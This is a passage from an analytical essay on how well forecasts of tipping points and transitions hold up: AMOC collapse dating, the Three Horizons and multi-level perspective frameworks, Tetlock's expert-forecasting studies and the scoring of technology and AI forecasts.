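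Sönke Ehret and colleagues (2022) ran a coordination game around the 2020 American elections. With neutral labels, groups moved quickly to a new norm after the researchers changed the incentives. With partisan images as labels and the same payments, groups got stuck in costly disagreement. If a trivial reminder of party identity can prevent tipping, a 25% rule is a poor guide to political questions.

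### Ecosystems and markets

In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues tested for ecological thresholds outside the laboratory by combining 36 meta-analyses, which covered more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and added nutrients. If thresholds were common, effects should stay small up to some level of pressure and then increase sharply. The team rarely found this pattern. Effects mostly grew steadily as the pressure rose, and they varied a great deal even under weak pressure.

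They also simulated data containing a threshold and found that modest random variation was enough to hide it. The test would therefore have missed many real thresholds, so its result is only weak evidence that they don't exist. It is much stronger evidence against looking for a safe limit in data of this kind. Rocha and colleagues attribute the negative result to a low signal-to-noise ratio. They add that many lakes do not show the two alternative states that textbooks describe, although the available data often record nutrient levels in the water, whereas the theory concerns the amount flowing in.

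Evidence for warning signals is similarly scarce. According to Rocha and colleagues, the common indicators are poor predictors of forest die-off, and maps of resilience made with different methods or data sometimes contradict each other. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecological tipping still use models because long, reliable records are rare.

Financial markets have daily price records going back more than a century. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) analysed three American and two European stock indices before major crashes and found a strong rise in variance but no critical slowing down. They concluded that growing shocks had probably caused the crashes and that the markets were not near a fold. Rising variance might still serve as a warning, but they conceded that it would also produce false alarms. Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi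 Wang found signs of slowing down before the crash of October 1987 but mixed results for the crises of 1997, 2000 and 2008.

Didier Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou based a dated forecast on a different kind of market signal. They argued in 2002 that herding among investors makes falling prices oscillate in a characteristic pattern. From this they forecast that the S&P 500 would rise until about the beginning of 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The index instead gained nearly 30% between the end of 2002 and the middle of 2004, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

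### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth, which keeps western Europe mild. In many climate models it has a strong state and a weak one, and adding enough fresh water to the North Atlantic switches it to the weak one. A collapse would cool north-western Europe substantially and shift the tropical rain belts.

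*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) contains the most prominent forecast of when this will happen. Peter Ditlevsen, who had found no warning in the ice core, wrote it with his sister Susanne, a statistician. Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used the sea surface temperature south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of this series have been above their normal range since about 1970.

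They then assumed that the current follows the standard equation for a fold,

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB

where X is the strength of the current, σdB stands for random shocks, and A and m are constants. The outside condition is λ, which is negative while the strong state exists and reaches zero at the fold. They assumed that λ was constant until 1924 and has since risen in a straight line. In one method they estimated the recovery rate in 55-year windows, converted it to λ and extended the line to zero. In the other they searched for the parameters that made the whole series most probable. To get a margin of error, they simulated 1,000 series from the fitted model and estimated a date from each.

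The dates have changed several times. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave different intervals in their April 2023 preprint and the article that July. To their credit, they openly reported a programming error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. They disclosed it in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), a note archived with their revised code, and the journal published their *Author Correction* (2025). The table also includes results from other choices of data and statistics, some from *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential collapse* by Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026).

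| Version | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Article as first published, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected article | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Corrected, subtracting the global average only once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues: a weaker assumption about A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues: no penalty on small values of A, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
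| Morr and colleagues: no penalty, improved code | – | 2042–5108 |

### What the date depends on

The equation contains a fold regardless of the data, so the method assumes that the current will tip and only estimates when. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 series from a system that cannot tip but has a declining trend and increasingly persistent shocks. The Ditlevsens' maximum-likelihood method gave a tipping date for every series.

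Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to other temperature records and to other substitutes for the current's strength. Some of the dates fell after the year 3000, and some series gave no date. This is partly because nineteenth-century ships took few measurements. The Ditlevsens' data set fills the gaps with values close to the average, which reduces the variance in the early decades and makes it appear to rise later. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in the observations, they put the tipping time anywhere between 2050 and never. They still found significant slowing down in the data, which suggests that the current has lost stability but doesn't imply a date.

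Morr and colleagues replaced the fold equation with a cubic one, which allows tipping but does not require it. It fitted the temperature record at least as well, and in the best fit the current weakened smoothly without tipping. They then generated artificial records from this smooth model. About 75% of them passed the Ditlevsens' test for rising variance and autocorrelation, and the Ditlevsens' dating method predicted a collapse around the middle of this century, even though the current in the model never collapses.

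That figure allows a rough estimate of how strongly the warning signs support a fold. Even if a current heading for a fold always passed the test, the likelihood ratio against the smooth model would be at most 1/0.75, or 1.33. A reader who gave the fold a 10% chance would raise it to at most about 13%. The ratio would be higher if the alternative were a current that was not weakening at all, so the test is better at detecting change than at identifying its cause.

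The corrected forecast will remain open until 2109, but scientists can test its equation sooner. If λ rises steadily from 1924 to zero in 2065, the recovery rate should be 53% of its original value in 2026 and 38% in 2045, and the variance should grow by about 40% between those years. If reliable measurements showed no such growth by the mid-2040s, that would be strong evidence against the forecast two decades before its central date.

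Other researchers have continued to publish dates. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used salinity near the southern edge of the Atlantic and put the collapse around 2050. *Persistent memory and tail-risk amplification in Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation variability* (2026) gives 10 to 35 years until the current is close to tipping, depending on how fast it loses stability. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that climate models overestimate the current's stability and that tipping could come much earlier than they suggest, but its abstract gives no date. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that none of the latest generation of models shows an abrupt collapse this century, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has lowered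 its confidence in that result.

The length of the record may be the hardest problem to solve. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the temperature record covers 150 years. In another simulated collapse, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They prefer a physical sign, the amount of fresh water that the current carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, and on that measure they think the current is heading towards tipping.

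Scientists would also need to agree on what counts as a collapse. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a simple model to show that the current could fail in stages, and that early-warning signals do not indicate whether a partial or a full collapse is coming. A post on RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, criticised a new paper for labelling as "no collapse" the same model behaviour that earlier studies had called a collapse. If the current weakened by 80% by 2070, a forecast of collapse could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on who scored it.

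In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts broadly agreed it will weaken as the planet warms. They also agreed that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose", partly because of false positives. The weakness of these signals doesn't make a collapse unlikely. The case for taking a collapse seriously comes mostly from physics and from models in which the circulation collapses when enough fresh water is added, though neither reliably predicts the year it would happen.

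### Claims of social tipping points

Ocean scientists have an equation, a physical mechanism and 150 years of monthly data, yet they still cannot agree on a date for a tipping point, and people who announce tipping points in society usually have much less to work with. In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit argued that researchers, especially those hoping for rapid action on climate change, too readily apply the term to social changes without showing that a tipping process is at work. She also warned that the language can create unrealistic expectations about how quickly societies change and how easily anyone can steer them.

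Milkoreit and colleagues reviewed definitions of "tipping point" in 2018 and found four recurring elements: more than one stable state, abrupt change, feedbacks within the system that drive the change, and limited reversibility. The Centola experiment shows the first three clearly. The players had two possible conventions, a few extra people changed the outcome, and each player who switched made it more profitable for the others to switch. Claims about tipping points in whole societies often rest on evidence of abrupt change alone.

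In *Setting up the physical principles of resilience*, Bertolami and Nyström (2026) write that scientists have observed tipping points in technological systems, and they list the steam engine, the smartphone and artificial intelligence. They name no threshold or alternative stable state for any of the three. Smartphones spread fast, but an ordinary S-curve describes that without a tipping point. The passage is only background to a model of the Earth's climate, so its imprecision does little harm there, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that technological tipping points are well established. Krueger and colleagues' 2026 review offers criteria for judging such claims, and a later section applies those criteria to AI.

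Sobkowicz (2026) is more careful in *Below the Surface*, where he asks whether science as an institution could collapse after decades of slow damage from bad incentives and falling trust. He declines to say whether it is near a tipping point, because the data are too fragmentary and the necessary warning indicators "do not yet exist".

Better records of cases in which no shift occurred would help settle many of these disputes. Rocha and colleagues note that researchers rarely document such cases and mostly publish those in which a shift occurred. For social conventions, researchers would need to count the committed minorities that reached a quarter of a population without changing its convention.

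## Three Horizons and the multi-level perspective in use

Governments, companies and schools have used Three Horizons and the multi-level perspective for about twenty years to plan change, often without wanting a forecast. Users judge them by whether they improve decisions. This standard differs from the one applied to long waves or energy curves, but claims that a framework meets it also need evidence.

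### Drawing the three curves

A Three Horizons map is a graph showing how common three ways of doing things are over time. The line for the present system starts high and falls, and the line for the hoped-for system starts near zero and ends up highest. The line for the transition rises in between and then falls.

Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues (2016), in *Three horizons*, describe how a group fills in the map, using the example of a Scottish local authority preparing for a new school curriculum:

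1. The group describes how the present system, the first horizon, is losing its fit with the world. In Scotland, digital teaching had made individual courses possible, which raised doubts about the roles of the teacher, the classroom and the school.
2. It describes the system it hopes for, the third horizon. The Scottish group wanted pupils to take more responsibility for their learning, and teachers to be learners too.
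3. It looks for places where people already work in the new way, which facilitators call "pockets of the future in the present".
4. It lists the innovations now under way, the second horizon. The Scottish list included massive open online courses, which were attracting a lot of attention.
5. It decides which parts of the old system to keep.

The group then sorts the innovations by whether they are likely to prop up the present system (H2−) or open the way to the new one (H2+). In a transport project, participants decided that faster and more efficient vehicles would relieve congestion for a while but increase demand and emissions. Linking transport to urban planning, walking and cycling could gradually change how people travel. Sharpe and colleagues add that the labels are open to debate, and that propping up the old system is not always wrong.

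The order of the steps matters because people who have already imagined a different system can more easily see which innovations merely extend the old one. Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026), a workshop guide, also covers the ideal future before returning to the innovations. It has participants describe the innovations in the conditional tense, as things that "could" help.

### McKinsey's great growers

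The method began as a tool for managing companies. Mehrdad Baghai, Stephen Coley and David White, consultants at McKinsey, set it out in *The Alchemy of Growth* (1999). Trapp (1999), in *Business Book of the Week*, summarises their advice that a company should defend its core business, build emerging businesses and plant the seeds of future ones at the same time. Trapp called this an attempt to mystify the obvious, though he expected the book to be valuable.

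The book drew on a study of 40 fast-growing companies. *Staircases to growth* (Baghai, Coley and colleagues, 1996) had listed them three years earlier, with average growth of 25% a year in sales and 32% in shareholder returns. Their later fortunes varied widely. Enron, which the article praised for growing in manageable steps instead of risking the whole company, went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Nokia dominated mobile phones for a decade and then sold its handset business to Microsoft. GE Capital needed government guarantees in the 2008 crisis. SAP, Samsung and Capital One became far larger. Compaq, whose turnaround the book held up as an example, dismissed its chief executive two months after Trapp's review, and Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2002.

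These cases don't give an overall success rate, and nobody seems to have published one for all 40. Similar lists have done about as well as chance. McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?* followed the companies praised in three other business books and put their odds of beating the market at 52 to 48. According to CFO magazine, the business scholar Phil Rosenzweig found that 30 of the 35 companies in *In Search of Excellence* became less profitable in the five years after that study ended.

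The consultants chose companies that had already grown, so some disappointment was inevitable. A company that kept growing by 25% a year would be 87 times as large after 20 years. They also measured each company over a different period, from four years for Nokia to 23 for the building materials firm CRH, and a short period can leave out bad years. Nokia's period began in 1991, after its failed diversification of the 1980s. The consultants also studied 15 cases of failed growth, but a real test would start with companies that had and had not adopted the three horizons, then follow both groups.

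### The dispute over time frames

Many companies assigned a fixed time range to each horizon. *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model* (Blank, 2019) gives typical figures of 3–12 months for improving existing products, 24–36 months for extending the business and 36–72 months for disruptive new products. Blank argued that using these fixed ranges had become dangerous, because Uber and Airbnb combined existing technologies in new ways and reached the market as fast as an ordinary product update. A company that expected disruption in five years could therefore lose its business within a year.

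Baghai replied in the comments that he and his colleagues had never meant the timing to be fixed. They had thought of the third horizon as 10–20 years away for some forestry companies and 18 months away for semiconductor companies. He also said they had defined the horizons by when a business would earn money, and that theirs was a model of growth, not innovation. Blank accepted these points but said people had come to associate the horizons with set times.

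Uber fits both accounts. It disrupted taxis within a few years, as Blank said, but it was a long-term business by Baghai's definition because it did not make an annual operating profit until 2023. A manager who used that definition to decide when to worry about competitors would have worried too late.

### The 2006 transport scenarios, twenty years on

Future Stewards, which now looks after the method, traces its use in futures work to a British government project on transport and other infrastructure, published in 2006. In *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Technology Forward Look*, Sharpe and Hodgson defined the horizons as about 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. They called the result a thinking tool, "not a prediction, plan or roadmap".

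Curry, Hodgson and colleagues (2006) wrote four scenarios for *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures*. They said the scenarios were not predictions and gave them no probabilities. But one of them, Perpetual Motion, about a rich and hyperconnected Britain, contained dated events, and those due by 2025 can now be compared with what happened.

| Perpetual Motion | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|
| From 2009, small devices keep consumers constantly online | Smartphones did this within a few years |
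| Work on new nuclear plants starts in 2013, and three of seven reactors are finished by 2025 | Builders poured the first reactor's concrete at Hinkley Point in 2018, and no new reactor was finished by 2025 |
| Encrypted identity devices reach the public after a popular pilot in Manchester | Voluntary identity cards did start in Manchester, in 2009, but a new government cancelled them in 2010 |
| Road transport produces half of carbon dioxide emissions by 2020 | It produced less than a third |
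| London starts moving its whole bus fleet to hydrogen in 2016, and hydrogen car sales are rising by 2025 | Battery buses and cars spread instead |
| Lifelike three-dimensional telepresence arrives in 2020 | Ordinary video calls became routine in 2020 because of the pandemic |
| Automated cars travel in convoys on major commuter routes by 2025 | None do |

Perpetual Motion was right about constant connection, and its date for telepresence was close, though for the wrong reason. On the other five rows, assuming that nothing would change after 2006 would have been more accurate. These results aren't a fair score for the whole exercise, because Perpetual Motion was one of four deliberately different stories. Curry and colleagues claimed more generally that the real future might contain elements of all four, but that would be true of almost any future.

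Sharpe and Hodgson came closer to forecasting when they wrote that it was "realistic to expect" highly automatic vehicles, under overall human guidance, within 50 years. They had been impressed by a desert race for driverless vehicles. No entrant got further than 10 miles in 2004, but five finished the 132-mile course a year later. Waymo's driverless cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities. Automated driving therefore came to British commuter roads later than in the scenario, but to some American cities decades earlier than the 50-year outlook required. These timing errors support Blank's warning about putting years on the horizons.

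They also expected small automatic passenger pods to start in places such as airports, shopping centres and historic town centres, and expand from there. Heathrow Airport opened a pod system in 2011, but no British town centre has followed.

### Evidence that workshops help

Sharpe and colleagues base their case for Three Horizons on their experience of using it in about 180 situations and training 135 people. In their account, it helps managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries see one another as useful instead of obstructive. During an inquiry into rural life, for example, commissioners whom others had considered stuck in one viewpoint offered ideas from the other viewpoints, which settled many disagreements.

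They say that the paper does not test the method's effectiveness, and they offer their conclusions as propositions for others to examine. Their testimony is good evidence that workshops can go well, but it comes from people who run them. It also doesn't compare the method with any other, so it can't rule out that a skilled facilitator would get the same results with a different diagram.

*The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), an outside evaluation, compared the 2006 infrastructure project with seven other British government futures projects, using surveys, citation searches and 50 interviews. It placed the infrastructure project in the third of four groups, with "moderate impacts in some sectors". One researcher said that the Department for Transport had used the scenarios in its business planning, but Dunleavy and colleagues could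 find nobody there to confirm it.

The best performers included a 2004 project on flooding, which finished before the three horizons entered futures work. Civil servants said it had partly influenced a decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. The comparison is weak evidence about the method, because flooding had a budget and an obvious government owner, which transport over 50 years lacked. But it does show that evaluators can look for effects on decisions and spending instead of asking whether participants enjoyed the workshop.

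### Niches, regimes and landscapes

Sharpe and colleagues suggest combining Three Horizons with the multi-level perspective when a group needs more depth. The Dutch researcher Frank Geels developed the perspective partly by studying how steamships replaced sailing ships.

In the early nineteenth century steamships were expensive and burned too much coal for long voyages. They survived in **niches**, protected uses where their advantages outweighed their faults, such as towing ships in harbour and later carrying subsidised mail. Sailing ships belonged to the **regime**, the established combination of shipbuilders, merchants, crews, ports and habits. The **landscape** is the background that nobody in the industry controls. Mass emigration from Europe created demand for faster and more reliable crossings, and the Suez Canal, opened in 1869, favoured steam because sailing ships could hardly use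 the canal. Engines improved, and steam took over freight by the end of the century.

The account is convincing, but Geels wrote it knowing the outcome. Most of the evidence for the framework consists of cases like this one, which analysts reconstructed after the new technology had succeeded. To learn whether supported niches tend to grow when outside pressure rises, researchers would also have to study niches that failed, such as airships and nuclear-powered merchant ships.

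Geels and Schot's 2007 article comes nearest to a testable version of the multi-level perspective. If strong outside pressure arrives before a niche innovation is ready, they expect the incumbents to adapt, or the regime to break up while several alternatives compete. They also proposed signs that an innovation is ready to take over, including a dominant design, powerful supporters, falling costs and a combined market share above 5%. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, passed 5% of world car sales around 2021 and 20% in 2024, which is consistent with the theory. Nuclear power also passed 5%, reaching about 17% of the world's electricity by the mid-1990s, but has since fallen to about 9%. Both technologies had powerful backers, and we would need to count many such cases to know how often these signs correctly predict a takeover.

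Critics have also objected that analysts can draw the boundaries of a regime wherever they like, and that the landscape is a residual category for influences that don't fit elsewhere. Geels answered these and five other criticisms in 2011, and defended the framework as a guide to interpretation that requires judgement. His answer is reasonable for a historian but less reassuring for a forecaster, because two analysts could describe the same industry in 2026 and disagree about whether its regime is under pressure.

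### Dutch transition management

In 2001 the Dutch government tried to use these ideas ahead of events by adopting transition management, an approach that Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and others had developed. Officials bring together a small group of innovators, who agree on a vision at least 25 years ahead and work backwards to possible paths. The government then supports small experiments along those paths, learns from them and adjusts the vision. The energy ministry set up groups of companies, researchers and officials to do this for gas, transport, greenhouses and other fields.

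In 2008 Florian Kern and Adrian Smith warned that established energy companies were capturing the programme. The head of Shell in the Netherlands led its task force, and the programme concentrated on technology at the expense of wider change. A year earlier, Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker had asked the more basic question of who gets to choose the future that the managers steer towards. A new government wound the programme down after 2010.

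Renewable energy supplied 7.4% of Dutch energy consumption in 2018, the lowest share in the European Union, compared with about 16% in Germany and 36% in Denmark. The Netherlands met its 14% target for 2020 only by paying Denmark to let it count some Danish surplus renewable energy as its own. The Dutch share rose to about a fifth by 2024, more than a decade after the programme had ended.

This is a poor result for a programme meant to speed up an energy transition, but it isn't decisive. The Netherlands had huge reserves of natural gas and almost no hydropower, so it would probably have trailed Denmark anyway. Supporters can also say that the programme ran for less than ten years of a planned 25 or more, and that some of its experiments may have produced benefits later, but none of this shows that it worked.

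In 2010 Geels and Geert Verbong described three possible future paths for the electricity system, which were adapting the existing grid, building an international "supergrid" for large-scale renewable energy, and relying on local generation. They judged the local path less likely than the other two, but they gave no dates or probabilities, so their judgement can't be scored. About a third of Dutch homes now have solar panels, and large wind farms have spread across the North Sea, so the system has taken parts of more than one path.

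### What a non-predictive tool would have to show

Practitioners respond to this kind of scoring by saying that their tools help people act. Sharpe and colleagues place forecasting in a separate category, for cases where the future extends the past within known limits. They argue that where the future depends partly on what participants decide, a tool should widen the choices and help people find their own role in the change.

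Moore's law shows why accuracy can be the wrong measure. Sharpe and Hodgson describe it as a statement of the chip industry's shared intention, because companies planned their research to meet its targets. The prediction came true partly because companies believed it. A successful Three Horizons vision could come true in the same way, and its accuracy would then reflect commitment and resources more than insight.

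The reply is fair, but it leaves open how anyone would know that a tool had failed. Evidence for a tool would have to show that groups using it made better decisions, or carried out more of their plans, than similar groups using something else. A trial to test this would not be hard to run. According to Future Stewards, the University of York teaches the method to 150–175 undergraduates, who use it to write plans for transforming parts of the city. The university could randomly assign half of them to another planning method and ask examiners to rate the plans without knowing which method each student had used.

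Sorting innovations into H2+ and H2− is also a prediction about whether each will replace the old system or prop it up, although practitioners rarely treat it as one. Groups could write down their answers with probabilities and check them ten years later. The open online courses on the Scottish map now look like an innovation that the old system absorbed, since pupils still mostly learn from teachers in classrooms. If eight in ten promising innovations end up this way, a group that marked every one H2− would be right 80% of the time, so groups would have to do better than that to show skill.

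Users slip gradually from mapping to forecasting. Sharpe and colleagues write that the third horizon "will be the long-term successor" to the present system. Workshops start by assuming that the present system is losing its fit, so participants draw its line falling whether or not there is evidence of a decline. A group could test that assumption before drawing the curve by asking which parts of the system are still gaining users. Once participants add a date to the map, or use it to decide what to stop funding, they are relying on a forecast, even if the workshop is not described as a forecasting exercise.

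## How forecasters with one big theory compare with others

The tests so far have scored theories, although people chose the dates, the measures and how confidently to state the predictions. Psychologists have scored the forecasters themselves to test whether people who reason from one large theory predict better than people who don't. Their largest studies cover thousands of forecasts, whereas most transition frameworks have produced only a handful.

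### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), 284 officials, professors, journalists and others made roughly 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003. PaperBackSwap's summary gives 82,361, probably because it counts the three outcomes rated for each question separately.

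According to jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question for Tetlock's experts was whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Each expert divided ten points among the three answers. Tetlock measured calibration (whether things rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't). He compared the experts with a "chimp" that gave every outcome equal odds, with rules that predicted the base rate or a continuation of the recent trend, and with statistical models fitted to past data.

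The experts did slightly better than random guessing and had trouble beating the base rates. The statistical models did better than all the people and all the simple rules, according to an issue of the online magazine Cato Unbound on expert prediction.

Tetlock also used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between two styles of thinking, which he called "hedgehog" and "fox". The names come from a line of Greek poetry, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, and forecast confidently. Foxes doubt grand theories, combine several explanations and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on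 long-term forecasts, and worse even than non-experts who followed the news.

Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, as LeCompte notes in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book. If, for example, upheaval follows in 20% of the cases where a theorist expects it, and the theorist gives it a 70% chance each time, the average Brier score is 0.41. Stating the base rate would score 0.16 (lower is better). Transition theorists are prone to this error because most of their theories predict the end of the present order. Batra, for example, predicted a depression in 1990.

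Tetlock has credited hedgehogs with predicting some events that few others expected, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, though they also raised many false alarms.

### Limits of the 2005 study

By Tetlock's later account, the experts in his study predicted better than chance but struggled to do better than educated people from other fields. He rejects the claim, often made by people citing the study, that it proves experts know nothing.

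The book also provides little evidence about very long forecasts. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years. No long wave or 80-year cycle could complete a phase in that time. He also found that accuracy fell towards chance by the fifth year, but by less than he had assumed from how people quote the result.

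The comparison of foxes and hedgehogs is correlational, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the gap. It also concerns how people use theories, and a theory could be broadly right even if its followers are too confident about its dates.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the winning team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Mellers' team called its best performers "superforecasters". About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at putting their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did well above chance, and were about as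 accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Those results are impressive, but a year is a short time for a theory of social transitions.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

A small side project of the original study involved much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

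Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of change would have scored about 0.078, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, against 0.128 for always giving the overall frequency. Both groups therefore had some skill, but expertise helped only on proliferation.

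Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. For proliferation experts it was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25. For the other forecasters it fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and on borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. To build a bomb, a country needs the means and a strong enough motive, and a specialist knows how to check both. Borders change for too many reasons to check this way. The collapse of a social order is probably more like a border change.

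The average 25-year forecasts show where the experts gained their advantage:

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Tetlock and colleagues connect this to foxes and hedgehogs in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to Treisman and two other commentators. They suggest that the non-experts reasoned from neorealism, the theory that states must provide their own defence because no higher power protects them, and so made forecasts that were too high for countries with nuclear-armed enemies. The table only weakly supports this. Neorealism should also have produced high forecasts for India and Pakistan, which both had nuclear-armed rivals,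 but the non-experts rated them lower than the experts did. The non-experts' forecasts are closer to the middle for nearly every country, as one would expect from people who knew less.

The samples were also tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988, 4 of them proliferation experts, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them proliferation experts. The proliferation result depends on only three countries that changed status. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as independent, although most countries appear six times. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' advantage would have shrunk quickly if Iran had gone nuclear and its neighbours had followed. The study does show that forecasts 25 years ahead can be informative, which some sceptics had denied.

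### Scoring old technology forecasts

People who score past predictions about technology get very different results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged them. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, any country had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

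The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same divide in forecasts for the year 2000 made in 1967 in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs were already an established trend in 1967. Muehlhauser (2016) also examined the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

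By contrast, S. R. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Most of this gap probably comes from how the studies defined success. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a prediction made in 1995 about 2020, that means between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Fye's team would count a technology that arrived in 2005 as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit.

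Kott and Perconti's method was generous in other ways. They left out vague predictions and had no baseline, such as the share of these technologies that laboratories were already developing in the 1990s. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasts missed. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that such forecasts can help to manage long-term research. An outside scorer would have been more convincing. Their method was strict in one respect, because they treated "possible if research succeeds" as a flat prediction.

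### Why scorers disagree about futurists

The same problems affect scores for individual futurists. Ray Kurzweil, whose list of milestones Korotayev reused, has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Counting only those that happened as written and by the stated date gives about 7%. The same standard gives the physicist Michio Kaku about 3%.

The same set of ratings can produce different accuracy figures, depending on how they are combined. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. "True" made up 12% of all the individual ratings, but only three of the 105 predictions count as true when the ratings for each are averaged.

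In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how the consultancy Arb Research, which he had commissioned, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about things like AI and weren't famous merely for having been right. Karnofsky rated Asimov best and Heinlein worst, but admitted that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. He also left near misses out of the totals. For a writer with 40 hits, 30 near misses and 30 clear misses, this gives a hit rate of 57%, compared with 40% if near misses count as misses.

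In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat part of Arb's exercise on one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten of the predictions Arb had found and gave seven of them the same score.

Muehlhauser's review explains why old forecasts are so difficult to score. Most have no probabilities and no simple rival forecast to compare them with, and many are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wider use of existing ones. Precise forecasts tend to concern quantities that grow smoothly. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Such quantities are much easier to predict than a change of social order, so a futurist's hit rate depends heavily on which kind of forecast they make.

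### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Forecasters with one big theory tend to predict too much change, but recent forecasts of AI mostly predicted too little. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and had made forecasts himself, some for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

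| Quantity and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
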